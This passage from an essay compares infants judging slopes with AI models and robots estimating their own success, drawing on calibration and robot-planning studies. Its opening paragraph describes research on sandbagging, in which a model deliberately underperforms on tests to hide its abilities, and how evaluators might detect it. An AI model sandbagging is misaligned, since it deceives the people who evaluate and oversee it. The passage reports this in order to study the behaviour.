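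An agent's misjudgement of its own ability can also protect people. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, perhaps to hide what it can do. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions but predicts that it can answer 95, and it targets a score of 50. If it picks 50 of those 95 at random to answer properly and deliberately fails the rest, it will score about 42. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would undershoot their target scores by enough for evaluators to notice.

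### Tasks without a slope

Steeper slopes are harder for every infant, so one who can't walk down a 20-degree slope will do no better on a 30-degree one. AI tasks can't be ranked by difficulty in this way, since a model may finish a long task and fail a short one that depends on an obscure library.

An infant can see how steep a ramp is, but a model has to work out how hard a task is from its description. The model can overestimate its chance of success because it misjudged the task or because it misjudged its own ability. On a dry ramp, an infant's error is more likely to be about its own ability.

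Barkan and colleagues avoided the need for a scale by building their contracts from tasks that every model had solved and tasks that every model had failed. This is like testing infants only on a 4-degree slope and a 50-degree slope. Because all the models had the same results on these tasks, the contracts can't show whether a model can judge its own ability. A model could have earned the maximum profit by accurately predicting which tasks are hard for language models in general, without any information specific to itself.

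Researchers can get closer to Adolph's method by having a model attempt each task many times, then choosing some tasks it nearly always completes, some it completes about half the time, and some it never completes. These tasks would differ between models, just as risky slopes differ between infants. The model would still have no visible angle to judge by, but an infant on a slippery slope can't see all of the difficulty either.

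### Where a model's estimate comes from

Infants learn their limits by moving, whereas a language model learns first from text, much of it written by people about people, and then from training that rewards some replies over others. When a model is asked how likely it is to succeed at a task, its output of 80% may be an estimate of its own ability, or it may be the kind of number that usually follows such a question.

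Models sometimes seem to give a default number when asked for a forecast. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a model to plan a robot's tasks and asks it for the probability of success. The prompt tells the model not to anchor on 0.8 and includes information about success rates in practice. The untrained agent in the household text game may also have been giving a default number, since it started every task with a forecast of exactly 50%.

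Training may also push models to answer even when they are likely to be wrong. If a test gives a point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, the best policy is to answer every question. Wang and colleagues suggest that training methods and leaderboards led models to ignore the penalties in their study, but they didn't train any models to test this. Damani and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence that rewards shape confidence, since their model became far better calibrated once it was also rewarded for accurate confidence.

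Training doesn't always make confidence less accurate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback often stated confidence that was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Kumaran found that internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Both results can hold because calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers, which is different from how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

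The influence of human text is harder to establish. Most text about AI describes older and weaker systems, so a model that based its forecasts on that text should underestimate itself. Text about skilled people doing similar work could lead it to overestimate itself. None of these studies traces a model's forecasts back to the text it learned from.

### Robots that estimate their own chances

Infants may judge slopes well because they have bodies, but designing an AI system for robots doesn't necessarily make it better than a chatbot at judging its own abilities. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave models photographs of real scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model for planning robot actions, declined only 16.5% of them, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined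 39.0%.

Changing the prompt raised the robot planner's figure to 93.6%, although a planner that declined everything would score 100%. The test is only partly about ability. Two of its eight categories cover impossible actions and actions the robot isn't equipped for, while others cover problems such as ambiguous requests. The models also saw only still images, so they couldn't test anything by moving.

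Systems that control robots directly can also act when they shouldn't. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six of them a blank instruction from 200 starting positions. None held still, and five completed some task in the scene on 30.5% to 94.0% of trials.

Robots can learn to judge their chances of success from their own results. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a system to predict how much progress a robot will make alone. The training leaves out periods when the robot was following a person's directions, because progress made with help would lead the system to overestimate the robot's own ability.

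In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot controller called π0.5 can ask another system, Astra, for help. The researchers returned π0.5 to 59 points where it had first asked for help and had it continue alone. It succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 100% in episodes where it got no help. From 13 points just before Astra took over, π0.5 succeeded 51% of the time. Like an infant's refusals, these requests reveal a judgement through action. π0.5 asked for help when failure was more likely, but it was cautious in its first requests, because it would usually have succeeded anyway.

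A description of a robot's body can replace some of this experience. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a written description of the simulated robot it controlled, including what was unknown about it. With the description, the agent took 50 minutes to write a program that put a drink can on a sofa. Without it, all 19 of the agent's grasp attempts had failed when it reached the 110-minute limit. The experiment had only one run per condition, and it measured success at the task, not the accuracy of forecasts. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) also uses general knowledge in place of experience. It rates terrain for four kinds of robot, and relies on another AI model's assessment for the one that has no recorded journeys.

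*VAMOS* (Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of whether the body matters. In this system, a general planner suggests several paths, and a separate estimator predicts whether a particular robot can follow them. The estimator was trained on recorded outcomes from simulations in which the robot started on varied terrain and moved in one of eight directions. It learned to predict the chance of success from the shape of the ground and the robot's position and heading. This prediction is very close to the definition of an affordance, since the same stairs get a high score for a legged robot and a low score for a wheeled one.

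The system scores each path by its worst point. This score is useful for choosing between paths, but it would overestimate the chance of completing one. If a path has ten points, each with an independent 95% chance of success, its score is 95% but the chance of getting through all ten is about 60%.

In tests with real robots, Guaman Castro and colleagues kept the same planner and changed only the estimator to suit the robot. When the wheeled robot could take either a ramp or stairs, its success rate rose from 60% to 90%. The details of the body matter, but the estimator learned them entirely from simulated attempts. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) forecasts also came from a model's own graded attempts, and that model had no body. A record of one's own successes and failures may therefore matter more than having a body.

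Even so, this estimator can't adjust its judgments to a new load, as toddlers wearing weighted packs did. Its inputs describe the ground and the robot's position and heading, but not the robot's load. If the robot carried a heavy load, the estimator would give each slope the same score as before, until someone retrained it with the load.
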